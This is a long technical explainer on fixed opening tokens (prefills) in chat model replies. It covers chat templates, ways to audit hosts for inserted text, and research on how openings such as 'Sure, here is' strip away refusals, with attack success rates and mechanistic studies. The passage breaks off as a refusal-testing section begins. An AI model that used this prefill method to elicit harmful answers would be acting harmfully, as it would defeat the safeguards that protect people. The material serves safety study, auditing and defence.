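# Fixed opening tokens in AI replies: their effects on compliance and accuracy, and how to test, secure and disclose them

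## What a fixed opening is, who inserts it and how to find it

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, which the model handles as a number called its token ID. The model uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program that runs the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times to produce a chat reply. The procedure is the same whoever wrote the earlier tokens, so anyone who controls the sequence can write the start of the reply and have the model continue it.

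Text supplied in this way is a fixed opening. Practitioners call the act prefilling and the text a prefill. (Engineers who run models also use "prefill" for the phase in which the hardware processes the input, before any output appears, and one document may use both senses.) Fixed openings have routine uses, such as making a model answer in a format that a program can read, or switching its reasoning on and off. They can also change whether a model refuses a request, how accurately it reasons and whether it corrects a mistake. "Sure, here is" is the best-known opening that attackers use to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse.

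### One conversation as the model receives it

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and a text. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, which code called the chat template produces from the list. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) shows how the template wraps each message in markers and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Any text the template adds after that last marker becomes the start of the reply.

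Many models also have a reasoning stage, in which they work through a problem before they answer. An opening and a closing think tag mark the start and end of this stage. In Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the closing tag looks like ordinary text but is a single token with its own number, 151668. Qwen's sample code searches the output for that token to find where the reasoning ends.

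The Chinese developer DeepSeek prints a complete example on the model card (the page a developer publishes with a model) for DeepSeek-V3.1. The conversation has a one-line system prompt, a first question that the model has already answered, and a sum. Rendered by the template, with the markers described in words and dots between the pieces, the sequence runs:

> *start of text* · You are a helpful assistant · *user marker* · Who are you? · *assistant marker* · *closing think tag* · I am DeepSeek · *end of text* · *user marker* · 1+1=? · *assistant marker* · **opening think tag** · ▲ *the model's own tokens begin here*

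The piece in bold is the fixed opening. It puts the model in a reasoning stage that the model did not start itself. With reasoning switched off, the template changes only the last token, writing a closing think tag instead, and the model goes straight to the answer.

The template also changed the earlier answer. In the message list, that answer contained the reasoning "Hmm" between think tags. The template deleted the reasoning and kept only the closing tag, so the history that the model receives differs from the text it originally produced. This matters to anyone who tries to reconstruct an old request from a saved conversation.

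### Who can write the opening

The developer trains the model and publishes a template with it. The host runs the model as a service and decides which template to load. In *DeepSeek V3.1*, vLLM's recipe for running that model on its open-source serving program, the host names a template file in the launch command. For tool calling, where the model makes a structured request to run an outside function such as a search, the file comes from vLLM's own collection. Hosts can also use templates published by third parties, such as *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a set of altered templates on Hugging Face. Its maintainers say that the official Qwen 3.8 template stops with an error if someone tries to turn reasoning off, and that theirs does not. Altered templates can also do harm, which is covered in the discussion of who should have write access.

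The deployer builds a product on the model, and its code can attach an opening to every request before the request reaches the host. The API user sends requests to an interface that the host or the deployer runs. If the interface allows it, the API user can insert an opening in two ways. One is to use a request setting that turns the template's reasoning mode on or off, which the vLLM recipe documents. The other is to end the message list with an unfinished assistant message, which the model then continues.

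What each party can see depends on where it stands along the path of the request.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its published template, and all traffic on its own service | What other hosts run with its open weights |
| Host | The full token sequence, including openings that arrive in a request | Which words a person typed and which the deployer's product added, unless the deployer labels them |
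| Deployer | What its product sends and what comes back | The host's rendering, unless the host publishes it or returns token IDs |
| API user | Their own request, the returned text, often a count of input tokens | The host's rendering and any additions by a deployer in between |

The person using a finished product sees the least, usually only the text that the deployer chooses to display. Even a model's developer can have a limited view when other companies host the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, checks other companies' hosting of them by sending requests and comparing the results, much as any customer would have to.

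### Three openings and their purposes

The simplest opening in wide use is a single character, the curly brace that begins an object in the JSON data format. Chat models often introduce their data with a polite sentence, which breaks any program expecting JSON. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, documentation written for a 2024 Claude model, tells the API user to supply the brace as the start of the reply, so that the model skips the introduction and continues the object. The same page suggests using a character's name in square brackets to keep the model in role during long role-play. Some providers have since stopped letting users supply the start of a reply.

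Researchers use the technique to get answers without reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning after being asked not to, compares six ways of encouraging or suppressing reasoning. Two add written instructions, one stricter than the other. The strongest starts the reply with "The answer is" and an open box for the result, which the model then fills in. This prevents the model from choosing the first token of its reply, which it can still do when given only an instruction.

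DeepSeek-R1's fixed opening was introduced to stop the model from skipping its reasoning. DeepSeek's model card reports that R1 sometimes wrote an opening think tag, a blank line and a closing tag, with no reasoning between them, and that this could hurt performance. The card therefore recommends forcing every output to begin with the opening tag and a line break. msr2000 added this recommendation later, in *Update README.md*, as three lines in a usage section that already covered sampling settings and system prompts. The chat template changed to match, and users noticed at once.

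Alibaba's Qwen team built the same device into QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025. The *QwQ-32B* model card explains the purpose in nearly the same terms, as preventing empty reasoning that degrades the output, and notes that the template already handles this. The template adds the tag to every reply, with no setting to leave it out.

Qwen3 deliberately uses the string that R1 produced by mistake. When a developer switches reasoning off, the template writes an opening think tag, a blank line, a closing think tag and another blank line, and the model answers from there. This works reliably because the Qwen team trained the models for it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage that mixes examples with and without reasoning. Those without reasoning keep an empty think block at the start of the response, so developers can suppress reasoning by adding that block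 to the template. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) adds that only the flagship models went through this stage. The smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and one of 30 billion, learned both modes by training on the flagships' outputs.

Qwen's documentation calls this setting the "hard switch". By default, the template inserts nothing, and the model either opens the reasoning stage itself or leaves it out.

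Qwen3 offers an unusually clean experiment because so little changes when reasoning is switched on or off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares instruction-following in the two modes. It checks the token sequences for all 541 prompts of the test it uses, on four sizes of Qwen3, and finds that the user's text always starts at the same position in both modes. Any difference in behaviour must therefore come from the inserted block. The discussion of how to choose an opening covers the switch's effect on accuracy.

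Even specialists do not always distinguish inserted text from generated text. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to avoid flawed reasoning, first says the switch causes the model "to emit" an empty block. A few lines later it gives the correct description, which is the one an auditor needs, that the template prepends the block and the model starts after the second blank line.

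### The audit, in order

To find the fixed opening, a tester runs a short conversation through the developer's template, with the option that opens the assistant's turn switched on, and prints the result as text. Whatever follows the final assistant marker is the fixed opening for that setting. The tester repeats this with reasoning on and off, and with tools if the product uses them, and records the versions of both the template and the model, because developers revise templates without changing the weights. Some models have no template file. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes with a Python program that builds the token sequence directly, and that vLLM wrote its own versions of that program in two programming languages. In such cases, the tester has to run the host's copy of the program.

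The next step is to log the exact tokens that enter the model, because a rendered template shows only what the host should send, and hosts can get this wrong without any error message. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running the earlier Kimi K2 on vLLM, describes one such error. Some past messages in the test conversations had empty text, which vLLM converted into a small data structure. The template expected plain text, so the structure's source code was printed in the prompt immediately after an assistant marker. An earlier reply therefore had an opening that no one had written and that no one could have found by reading the template alone. The engineer recommends treating the list of token IDs as the final authority, since two strings that look alike on screen can consist of different tokens.

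The log has to be recorded at the time of the request, because rendering a saved conversation afterwards gives a different sequence, as the V3.1 example suggests. The user lewtun describes this problem in *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, having met it while training a small model derived from R1 to reason in a set format. When asked for 1+1, the model reasoned and answered 2. When lewtun passed the finished exchange back through the template, the reasoning was missing, because the template removes everything up to the closing think tag in earlier answers.

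The next step is to compare the logged input with the returned text. Most software returns only what the model generated, so a fixed opening that the template wrote is missing from the reply. Qwen's sample code for QwQ, for example, counts the input tokens and removes that many from the start of the output. When the opening is a think tag, its absence is visible because the reply has a closing tag but no opening one. The reply to lewtun's sum begins mid-thought with "First, I recognize", and an unmatched closing tag appears several sentences later.

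Hosts have had to explain to worried customers why output can contain a closing think tag but no opening one. SambaNova's *Behavior of ‹think› Tag in QwQ-32B Model Responses* tells them that nothing is broken, but it says the model "may skip" the opening tag, which is slightly inaccurate because the tag was already in the model's input. Qwen's card for a later model that always reasons is more accurate: it says the template includes the opening tag, so output with only the closing one is normal.

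The missing tag caused practical problems. After the R1 template changed, kebeliu reported in *Adding ‹think›\n after chat template will cause vllm to not return reasoning_content* that vLLM's separate field for reasoning came back empty, because the software looked for an opening tag that was no longer in the output. In lewtun's project, the training program rewarded correctly paired tags, but the model could never receive the reward because the opening tag was in the prompt.

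A closing tag with no opening tag is strong evidence that something upstream wrote the opening one. The absence of such a tag proves little, because a host can remove the whole reasoning stage before it returns the reply, move it to another field, or put the opening tag back. One answer to kebeliu suggested adding the tag to the start of the response in one's own code, which makes the transcript look as if the model wrote every character. Openings that contain no tags leave no such trace. If the host drops an inserted "Certainly" from the output, the reply just starts a little abruptly.

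Finally, a tester can send the same messages to every host that serves the model. A sharper test is possible if a host also offers a plain completion interface, which accepts a raw prompt and applies no template. The tester renders the conversation into a prompt, sends it to that interface, and sends the original messages to the same host's chat interface. Both use the same weights and hardware, so a consistent difference between the replies points to the host's handling of the template. The engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM found the main fault in that setup this way.

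### Differences between hosts

That fault is the best-measured case of a template changing what an open model does. Moonshot has a public test of 4,000 requests, many of which should lead to a tool call. Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM. On vLLM, the prompt ended right after the user's message, without the tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering it. Kimi's code accepted the option that adds those tokens but didn't declare it by name. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only declared options, so it silently dropped this one.

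After Moonshot corrected its template files, the count rose to 971 according to the account's text, or 1,007 according to its results table. Those figures reflect more than one repair, including the fix for the misprinted empty messages, and the account doesn't report them separately. The missing start-of-reply tokens probably explain most of the gap, since sending a correctly rendered prompt by hand had already fixed most of the failures. Part of the remaining gap was unrelated to templates. Moonshot's service prevents the model from calling tools that the request did not offer, which vLLM did not do at the time.

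Strictly speaking, this is a case of a missing opening rather than an inserted persuasive phrase. A few structural tokens were absent where the reply begins, and without them the model often did not respond as the assistant.

Other gaps between hosts are well documented and mostly unexplained. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compared hosts of a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by the share of tool calls in the right format. Moonshot's own service and Fireworks reached 100%, several others fell between 95% and 99.9%, and Parasail and vLLM were at about 87%. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b through a mathematics contest 32 times on each host and got surprisingly different scores. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*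 (ndurner) puts Amazon's service about 10% behind the leader on that contest and 6.3 percentage points behind on a set of hard science questions.

Neither comparison identifies a cause. A host may have compressed the weights to save memory, capped the length of replies or misread the model's output, and each of these can lower accuracy even when the template is correct. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* also treats templates as a possible cause, and its list of checks begins with a mismatch between the template on Hugging Face and the one used by the developer's own service. Different scores between hosts are a reason to run the audit, but they can't replace it.

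### What an outsider can infer

If the model is open, a customer who cannot see the host's template can render the official one on their own computer, count the tokens and compare the total with the number of input tokens the service reports. Most services report this number for billing.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, did this on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Of the 358 models and services listed there, they could compute a reliable count for 75 open chat models. They sent each model short messages, each three times, and found that the counts for 44% of the models differed from the official template's. Some were lower, and some varied from call to call. Nine were higher by a constant amount: 25 tokens for one small Llama model, 12, 7 and 6 for three others, and 1 for each of the remaining five.

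Wang and colleagues interpret the constant surpluses as hidden system prompts, which is a sensible guess for a surplus of 25 tokens. But the count doesn't show where the extra tokens are, because tokens after the assistant marker raise it as much as tokens before the user's message. A surplus of one could be a think tag, a stray line break or a duplicated start marker. The method also misses any replacement of equal length, relies on a figure the host reports, and gives a wrong result if the customer renders the template with reasoning on while the host has it off.

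The returned text can also be tested. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a host's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the two differ by more than chance. The test is meant to catch hosts that substitute a cheaper model, but the paper also tries it on a model with a hidden system prompt.

The method is oversensitive for that purpose. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five small models fixed and changed only the system message, in three ways. The rank-based test wrongly reported a different model in 8 of 15 cases, and an older text-comparison test did so in 10 of 15. Even a system message of one space caused this error in the older test on three of the five models. Their own method, which ignores wording and checks which of several equivalent tools the model picks, was wrong in 1 of 15 cases.

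This sensitivity is useful for detecting inserted text. If the wording has shifted but the choice of tools has not, the host is more likely to be running the right model with something added to its input. The nine OpenRouter services that Wang and colleagues examined closely mostly fit this explanation. Five had surplus tokens, and the older text test rejected all five, while the tool test rejected only the one with 25 extra tokens. But nobody outside those hosts knows the true configuration, and two of the four services with no surplus also failed the older text test while passing the tool test. None of these tests can recover the inserted words or locate them in the sequence.

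With closed models, even the token count can't be determined, because there is no official template to render. Comparing a company's chat product with its API does not help much either. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) makes this comparison for seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, but had to match each product to the closest documented API model, because the companies do not generally disclose which model version the chat product uses. A difference between the two might therefore come from the opening, the system prompt or the model.

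The clue people notice first, a phrase that begins every reply, is weak evidence of insertion because training produces the same pattern. The empty think block is an example. R1 wrote it unprompted. In Qwen3, the template inserts it when the hard switch is off, but the team also trained the model to write it when the user's message contains a flag asking for no reasoning. The full token sequence is nearly the same whether the template or the model writes the block.

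Someone with access to the weights can check whether an opening comes from the template or from training by removing it from the template and sampling some replies. A phrase that still appears every time comes from training. Lewtun explains that DeepSeek's smaller models have a prefilled tag because, without it, they tend to fall back into the format of the models they derive from, so in their case the template was supplying the opening. R1 itself later came to depend less on the template. In its notes on the May 2025 update, reproduced on NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* page, DeepSeek no longer calls for adding the tag to make the model reason.

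## Why the first tokens shape the rest of a reply

Whether a template or the model itself writes the opening, the model continues from the same tokens. A little probability theory explains most of what follows. Call the request x, the opening c and the rest of the reply y. Then:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The probability of a complete reply is the probability that the model starts with the reply's opening tokens, multiplied by the probability that it produces the rest given that opening. This is true however the model works, because it only splits one probability into two factors.

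When someone else supplies the opening, the first factor no longer matters, because the model doesn't choose c, however unlikely it was. The second factor is unchanged because the tokens are the same. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) defines a prefill attack as one in which the attacker fixes the first k tokens to get past a refusal, and the model conditions everything after them on both the request and the inserted text.

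### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. It begins 98% of its replies with a refusal and 2% with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is". It goes on to give a harmful answer in 1% of the replies that begin with a refusal and 90% of those that begin with an affirmative phrase.

| Opening | How often the model picks it | Harmful answers after it | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests |
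|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 98% | 1% | about 10 |
| Affirmative | 2% | 90% | 18 |

The model therefore gives a harmful answer to about 28 of 1,000 requests. If someone supplies the affirmative opening every time, all 1,000 requests fall into the second row, and the model gives a harmful answer to 900 of them, even though its weights haven't changed.

Ordinary testing can miss this. A tester who samples normal replies sees the affirmative start only 20 times in 1,000, so the overall rate of harmful answers stays low even though 90% of replies with that start are harmful. Training can also improve the test result without changing that 90%. If further training makes the affirmative start ten times rarer, at 0.2%, the overall rate of harmful answers drops from 2.8% to about 1.2%, but forcing that start is as effective as before.

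Unlike the requests in the example, real requests vary in how harmful they are. A model that occasionally starts with "Sure" probably does so on the milder requests, so those replies are a poor guide to what the same opening would do on the worst ones. To measure that effect, a tester has to force the opening on every request.

### Safety training that changes mainly the first tokens

How much a real model's behaviour changes when its opening tokens are forced depends on its safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the safety training of that period was shallow, because it mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. In the extreme case they describe, using the same factorisation, training pushes the probability of a harmful answer's first token down to zero but leaves the probability of the rest,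 given that token, at one. The product is zero, so the model looks safe, but anyone who writes the first token gets the entire answer.

Qi and colleagues tested how close real models came to this by comparing the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

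The chat models refused in very uniform language. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then prefilled the base models' replies with refusals of this kind. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%, and the same words reduced Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even the least effective of the five refusals tested reduced the rate to 16.4% for Llama and 14.1% for Gemma. A model with no safety training can therefore behave almost as safely as a trained one when its reply is made to start with a refusal, because it has learned from ordinary text how refusals continue.

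For the token-by-token comparison, the researchers used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 to generate a fixed set of harmful answers to the 330 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the chat model and the base model the request and the answer so far, and compared the probabilities the two assigned to the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, when the chat model predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as its base model did.

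Some of the decline probably occurs because the text itself narrows down what can come next, so any two related models will agree more as it goes on. This can't account for all of the decline, because a version of Llama that Qi and colleagues retrained as a remedy (described with the other defences) differed far more from the base model at later positions in the same answers.

Prefilling gave results that fit the comparison. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, was 42.1% for the Llama chat model when the reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, and the next 35 added about 15 points. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples also changed its predictions for the first few tokens the most. Six update steps raised its rate of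 harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the replies used in safety training. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, where the model earns rewards for its own replies, a model that has learned to start with a refusal almost never produces a harmful start, so training rarely has one to penalise.

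Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training adjusts a model in proportion to how poorly it predicted each token of the example. A base model predicts the first words of a refusal poorly but, given those words, predicts the rest fairly well, so the adjustment concentrates on the first tokens. Lyu and colleagues prove this for a base model that predicts every later token with near certainty. They also tested two real base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of reply, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

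However, it levelled off at around one half, well short of near-certainty. Lyu and colleagues point out that one half is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well. But training still pushes up the score of a token with a probability of one half at half the maximum strength. The proof shows why shallow training is likely, but the measurements don't establish how much of the effect it explains.

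Newer work suggests that shallowness comes from particular training methods rather than from language models themselves. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, though it cites Qi and colleagues for this and does not measure a range of current models. Its own method trains the model to write a short assessment of the request and then a decision. The divergence between the trained model's predictions and the base model's spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout the reply on its safety data and low on general data. A high divergence rules out the simplest form of the problem, in which safety training leaves the later tokens untouched. It does not prove that a model will resist a forced opening, because the predictions could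 differ in unhelpful ways.

### Where in the reply the refusal fails

Qi and colleagues showed that the first tokens matter without looking at what happens inside the model. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked inside small open models by reading and altering their activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each token on the way to a prediction. Kwon used the opening "Sure, here is" and took the harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection.

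On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, refusals fell from 100% to 3%. To check that the other replies were harmful, Kwon read a sample of 50. Of these, 48 did not refuse, and 45 of those 48 contained coherent harmful content. On three more models with up to 3.8 billion parameters, refusals fell from 98% to 5%, from 63% to 0% and from 100% to 0%. Two larger models still refused slightly more often, with refusals falling from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

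The model's activations still seem to mark a request as harmful when the opening leads the model to comply. Kwon tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The probe scored how harmful the request appeared at the last token of the prompt, from 0 to 1. Requests that the 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with under the attack averaged 0.975. Under normal conditions, harmful requests, which the model refused, averaged 0.966, and harmless ones averaged 0.055.

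Part of this result was certain in advance, as Kwon acknowledges. These models compute the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so an opening placed after the prompt cannot change the harm signal at the prompt. The experiment shows that this signal was strong and that the model complied anyway. The signal does seem to matter somewhat when the opening is weaker. With a noncommittal opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29, and it was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores. The link was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

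Kwon next tried to restore refusals while leaving the opening in place. The first method took the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and added it at chosen positions within the opening and the 18 tokens generated after it. Adding the direction over the first half of this stretch, which covers the opening and about seven generated tokens, produced refusals in 42% of cases. Adding it over the whole stretch produced refusals in 41%. The rate was 6% when the direction was added over only the second half, even at double strength, and 9% when it was added only at the position where free generation begins.

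Some of the 42% comes from the disturbance itself. In a separate run on requests that weren't used to find the direction, the harm signal again restored refusal 42% of the time, while random directions of the same size restored it 13% of the time. A cruder version of the experiment failed its control. Replacing the full activations at the start of the reply with those typical of a harmful request restored refusal every time, but so did replacing them with those typical of a harmless one. Disrupting the continuation was enough to make this model refuse.

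Kwon also tested adding the signal only to the generated tokens, not to the inserted opening tokens, and refusals never rose above 3%. The signal has to be added at the inserted tokens, and continuing it over the next few tokens strengthens the effect.

A second method worked better. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its normal refusals, subtracted the average from early in its compliant replies, and added the difference during the attack. On new requests, this restored refusal in 74% of cases when applied to the first half and in 78% when applied throughout. Random changes of the same size never restored refusal. The method did not make the model refuse everything, since refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Results were similar on a second model, Phi-3-mini, where applying the change to the first half restored refusal in 69% of cases.

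### Ordinary conditioning or a disabled safety mechanism

Two explanations fit these results. One is that safety training builds a mechanism that checks for harm, and the affirmative opening switches it off. The other is that the opening, like any text given to a language model, makes a matching continuation more likely, which makes a refusal less likely.

Kwon's third intervention helps distinguish between them. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when they compute the next one. Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the opening, so that they could no longer draw on it directly. As a control, Kwon removed an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base versions of the models, which have no safety training and so no safety mechanism to switch off.

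| Model | Measure | No cut | Attention to the opening cut | Equal cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version | Refusals | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version | Harmful content | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version | Harmful content | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Harmful content | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Cutting the connection to the opening reduced harmful content by 33 points in the small chat model and by 39 in its base version. If the opening worked mainly by disabling a safety mechanism, the cut should have made much less difference in the base model, which never had one. The similar drops point to ordinary conditioning. After the cut, the chat model tends to refuse, whereas the base model has no refusal to fall back on and its harmful answer becomes incoherent.

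A test by Kwon also supports this reading. The model received the same harmful requests, but with an opening that cheerfully promised a poem. It hardly ever refused, yet none of its replies gave harmful instructions, compared with 47% of those that opened with "Sure, here is" in the same run. The agreeable tone was enough to prevent a refusal, and the rest of the reply then followed the direction set by the opening.

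Safety training does have some effect. When Kwon cut the attention, some probability moved away from the compliant continuation. In the chat model, about 24% of that probability went to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon can't tell whether this is a suppressed refusal mechanism becoming active again or just the model's default when nothing else influences it. The experiment also measured only how the opening keeps a reply compliant, not how it makes the reply compliant at the start, because the model predicts its first free token from the last token of the opening and the cut applies only to generated tokens.

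The evidence comes from one author and mostly from small models. Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, cutting attention to the opening did not restore refusals (20% with the cut, 24% without), but it did remove the harmful content. Most runs also used the model's most likely token at each step. With some randomness, as in normal use, adding the harm signal restored 21% of refusals, down from 50%. These percentages may not carry over to the largest current models. The base-model comparison is more reliable because the result was the same at both sizes Kwon tried.

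Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, studied newer models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured a refusal signal (words such as "sorry" and "cannot") and a harm signal (words such as "illegal" and "dangerous") token by token, from just before the reply, through the forced opening and into the free text. Both signals weakened during the opening. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless conversations, while the harm signal stayed above that level and remained detectable in the text that followed.

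This is compatible with Kwon's finding of an intact harm signal, because the two studies measured different places. Kwon measured the signal at the prompt, which the opening can't affect, while Yang and colleagues followed theirs into the reply. Their curves need some caution, because a reading taken inside the opening partly reflects the words there. In Kwon's models, an innocent phrase about a fun fact at the start of the reply lowered the harm reading there even more than the attack did. The falling refusal signal could therefore partly reflect the absence of refusal in the text. The failed attacks are stronger evidence that the signal matters, because Yang and colleagues saw it recover during the free text in those cases.

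### Changing one token and keeping the next 199

Refusal is unusual because training has given it a few stock phrases at a fixed place. The length of a model's reasoning has no such marker, but the first token affects it too. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these models began their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First" more than 92% of the time. Reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was much longer on average.

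The difference in length might have arisen because "Okay" tended to open replies to harder problems. Liu and colleagues tested this by forcing each of the four opening words on every problem, and the difference remained.

The first token may shape the rest of a reply in small steps, with "Okay" leading to a chatty first sentence, which leads to a more roundabout second one, and so on. To test this, the researchers took finished reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced the first token, kept tokens 2 to 200 and let the model continue from there. If the first token worked only through the text that followed it, the swap should have had no effect, because that text was still in place.

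| Model | First token unchanged | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1,461 more tokens, 88.6% correct | 419, 86.3% | 525, 86.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 1,019 more tokens, 94.8% correct | 483, 93.7% | 347, 94.5% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 1,348 more tokens, 89.0% correct | 683, 86.6% | 666, 85.9% |

The remaining reasoning shrank by roughly half to three quarters. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model had to work out how many goldfish a shop had sold. Starting with "Okay", it used another 659 tokens and rechecked its calculation several times, whereas starting with "First", it used another 224 and checked less. Both versions reached the correct answer, 110.

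The reverse swap, replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay", lengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's remaining reasoning from 240 tokens to 1,104 on a harder set of competition problems and raised its accuracy from 71.3% to 79.9%. On the school problems, the same change added only about 30 tokens and barely changed accuracy. The edited text can read oddly because a sentence written to follow "Okay" doesn't always fit after "First". But the models still solved most of the problems, so a general breakdown probably didn't cause the change in length.

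Liu and colleagues then looked for where the first token most affects the model's predictions. They ran the same text through the model with "First" and with "Okay" at the start and compared the predictions at every position. The predictions barely differed at most positions, and the most sensitive 10% accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. Attention to the first token also tended to be higher at these sensitive positions, which were more common early in the text, though some came much later.

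Blocking attention to the first token at the sensitive positions reduced the difference in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96% on the two mathematics sets. Blocking it at every third position, regardless of sensitivity, reduced the difference less, even though it affected more positions. In a second test, the researchers left the first token alone and, at the sensitive positions only, drew the next token from the predictions the model would have made with the other first token. Using the predictions for "Okay" made reasoning that began with "First" 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and using those for "First" shortened reasoning that began with "Okay" by 53% to 90%.

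The effect depends on the task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, changing the first token to "To" or "First" shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%. For two of the three models, blocking every third position had a larger effect than blocking the sensitive ones. All three models learned from the same teacher model, so they may share a pattern that other model families lack. Liu and colleagues altered the sensitive positions only as a group, so their results don't show which of those positions matter.

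Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate "Okay" with long reasoning in training, where the word may often have begun long, self-questioning solutions. The word's meaning does not itself call for such reasoning. If they are right, an opening can cue a whole style of answer, and edits to the training data can create new cues, which matters when choosing an accurate opening.

### Whether an opening commits the model

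The evidence partly supports the common claim that the first words of a forced opening commit a model to an answer. Their influence is strong, since a three-word opening reduced one model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. It also acts early. In Qi and colleagues' prefill test, most of the effect came from the first five tokens, and in Kwon's experiments, cutting attention to the opening had no effect if the cut came after the first nine generated tokens.

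"Early" needs a scale, though. Kwon's second half ends 18 tokens into the generated text, about one sentence of a normal reply. Liu and colleagues found that a single token still changed the outcome after 199 others. Their result concerns the length of reasoning and Kwon's concerns refusals, so both can be right. Together they suggest that an opening can keep influencing a reply long after it has settled whether the model refuses.

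A model can still turn back after its opening tokens, so the word is misleading where it implies otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B refused 24% of harmful requests after "Sure, here is", without any intervention. Llama-2's chat version did not produce a harmful reply in 43% of cases, even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer already in place. Lyu and colleagues showed that a reply can also turn from a refusal that is well under way to a harmful answer if harmful text appears in the middle of it. Kwon's restored refusals are weaker evidence because a researcher had to edit the model's activations to get them. They show that the capacity to refuse survives the opening, but not that the model will use it unaided.

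The content of the opening also affects how hard it is for a model to switch to refusing. When Kwon added the harm signal to replies that began with just "Sure", up to 86% of them became refusals. With a longer opening that described what would follow, between 6% and 12% did.

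## Measuring what an opening does to refusals

The same opening can barely affect one model's refusals but remove most of another's, and changing a line break can matter as much as changing a word. Anyone choosing an opening therefore has to measure its effect on the model that will use it.

### The test

A tester needs two sets of requests. The model should refuse every request in the harmful set. Public collections of harmful requests include AdvBench, with 520 requests, StrongREJECT, with 313 on subjects from disinformation to violence, and ClearHarm, with 179 that are unambiguously harmful, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

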